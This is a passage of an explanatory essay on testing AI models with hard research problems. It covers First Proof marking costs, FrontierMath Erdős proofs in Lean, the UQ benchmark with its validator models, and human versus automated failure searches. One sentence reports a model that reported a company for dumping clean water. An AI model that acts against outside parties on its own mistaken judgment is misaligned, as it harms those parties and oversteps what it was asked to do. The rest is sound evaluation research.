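These tests cost little to run but take a lot of expert time to mark. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers to the second batch cost $117. The 30 referees met for two days to mark 39 solutions, which is up to a day and a half of expert time for each. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calling this a "painful, thankless task". Many of the solutions explained routine steps in minute detail but skipped the hardest one, or cited a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. The third batch introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so that a system would do better to leave a problem blank than to submit a bad proof.

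### Questions that nobody has answered

Contributors to First Proof had to know the answers to their own problems. Without that requirement, a tester can stump a model with almost no effort by copying out a famous unsolved problem. The model's failure isn't evidence of a blind spot, because nobody else can solve the problem either. But if the model solves it and someone can verify the solution, the model has produced something new.

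According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems, by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems designed for only the top human experts. Epoch AI therefore began testing models on problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, is a version that a computer can mark. It contains 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most difficult and interesting.

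Each problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, and a program checks that every step is valid and that the result settles exactly that statement. Nobody has to know the answer in advance or read the proof, but someone has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Bloom did this for the statements that Epoch AI had translated automatically.

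Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra initially solved two of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, while four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three, so a single failure may be bad luck. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

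A model can also fail this test even with the right mathematical idea. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A $300 budget would probably not cover writing a Lean proof that long.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, which were chosen for their difficulty. That is a quarter of the list in about two months, although the solutions didn't have to meet the benchmark's budget. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

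Most questions can't be written in Lean, and UQ tries to deal with those. Nie, Liu and colleagues started with about 3 million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and chose 500 in three stages:

1. A program kept questions that were at least two years old, had attracted plenty of views and votes, and had no answers. This left 33,916.
2. One model tried to answer each question, and another judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. It also estimated how likely the answer was to be right and how likely an expert was to find one, and rejected questions that seemed too easy. This left 7,685.
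3. People reviewed the remaining questions and selected the final set, which ranges from mathematics to the titles of half-remembered science-fiction books.

UQ has no reference answers, so it uses models called *validators* to reject bad responses before people review them. A validator checks a response for factual and logical errors, and checks whether the original question can be inferred from it. It can repeat each check several times, and a response may have to pass a majority or all of them. People with relevant expertise then judge the remaining responses. In 2025, the best model's responses passed the validators on 15% of the questions, and people had confirmed that some of these were correct.

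The method assumes that recognising a wrong answer is easier than finding a right one. Nie, Liu and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where they could compare the validators' verdicts with the answer key. As models became stronger, they improved faster at judging answers than at producing them. This supports the approach, though errors in the exam's answer key add some noise. The researchers warn that validators are often wrong, and use them only as a first filter.

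### People and automated searches compared

A fair comparison would give people and an automated search the same target, budget and independent checkers. The studies above used different targets and tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison.

Automated searches can find failures more cheaply than people can. ProbeLLM can find one for about 33 cents. In the 2019 study, workers took an average of 283 seconds per confirmed failure, which comes to about $1.18 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, before paying anyone to check it. Those workers also faced much weaker models.

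Neither approach produces failures that a tester can trust without checking. When other people checked the failures that workers claimed, they confirmed about half of those from 2019 and about six in seven of those from Sheng and colleagues' study. Six of the 20 ProbeAgent environments that people inspected were flawed. The ProbeAgent rate isn't directly comparable with the other two, because it covers finished tests whether or not the target failed them.

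A program can write test cases on 30 subjects as easily as on one, while people do best in subjects they know. But both tend to repeat whatever works. Workers writing questions about photographs kept asking how many of something there were, and trained generators reused a few templates unless their reward included a bonus for variety.

People still seem better than models at noticing a new kind of failure. Researchers came up with the altered riddles, and others recognised that it was odd for a model to report a company for dumping clean water. But models can also invent questions. Gilbert describes a colleague who gave models several recent papers in his field and asked for follow-up questions. One was good enough that answering it would have made a paper, which left him "stunned, excited, and demoralized".

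The colleague's model had written a research question without knowing the answer, and a test case needs both. Mathematicians who publish a new theorem supply a hard question and a checked answer. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes two benchmarks, LemmaBench and arXivMath, that collect problems from recent papers, partly because models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The answers still come from people, but nobody has to write a problem specifically to stump a model.

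This makes it hard to identify a human-only test case, one that a person can write and check but that no available automated method produces. A tester would have to show that good searches for something similar had failed, and none of these studies tried to.

### Running out, or changing?

The best evidence that people are running out of problems that stump models comes from mathematics. If the top system solves nine out of ten research problems, the chance p that a problem stumps it is about 0.1. If a mathematician takes three weeks to solve and write up each problem, producing one that beats the system would take about 30 weeks, before anyone has checked the failure. (Ten problems are too few to estimate p well, and the three weeks are invented.) The mathematician would have done most of that research anyway, which is presumably why these tests are possible at all. People can keep supplying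 harder results, but only as fast as they can prove new theorems.

The case is much weaker outside mathematics and similar fields, where questions have definite answers and AI companies compete for high scores. The linguistics expert was finding fewer tasks that stumped models, but he was still finding some. Models also still make mistakes on the everyday questions in Humanity's First Exam. These questions take minutes to write and check, so they can be affordable even if they rarely stump a model. To use invented numbers again, if an attempt costs $2, the model fails 3% of the time and 90% of the failures are valid, a usable stumper costs about $74. A low failure rate is a bigger problem for a professor writing expert questions, because each attempt costs more.

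The ways to stump a model also seem to be changing. A tester can ask for more than a correct answer, as First Proof did in its third batch. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the referees judged that only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil did better on citations, with seven out of ten, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for writing quality. A mathematician who wants a readable proof with traceable sources can therefore still find failures on problems the model can solve. Finding these failures requires someone to read the proofs, so the work shifts from writing the question to judging the response.
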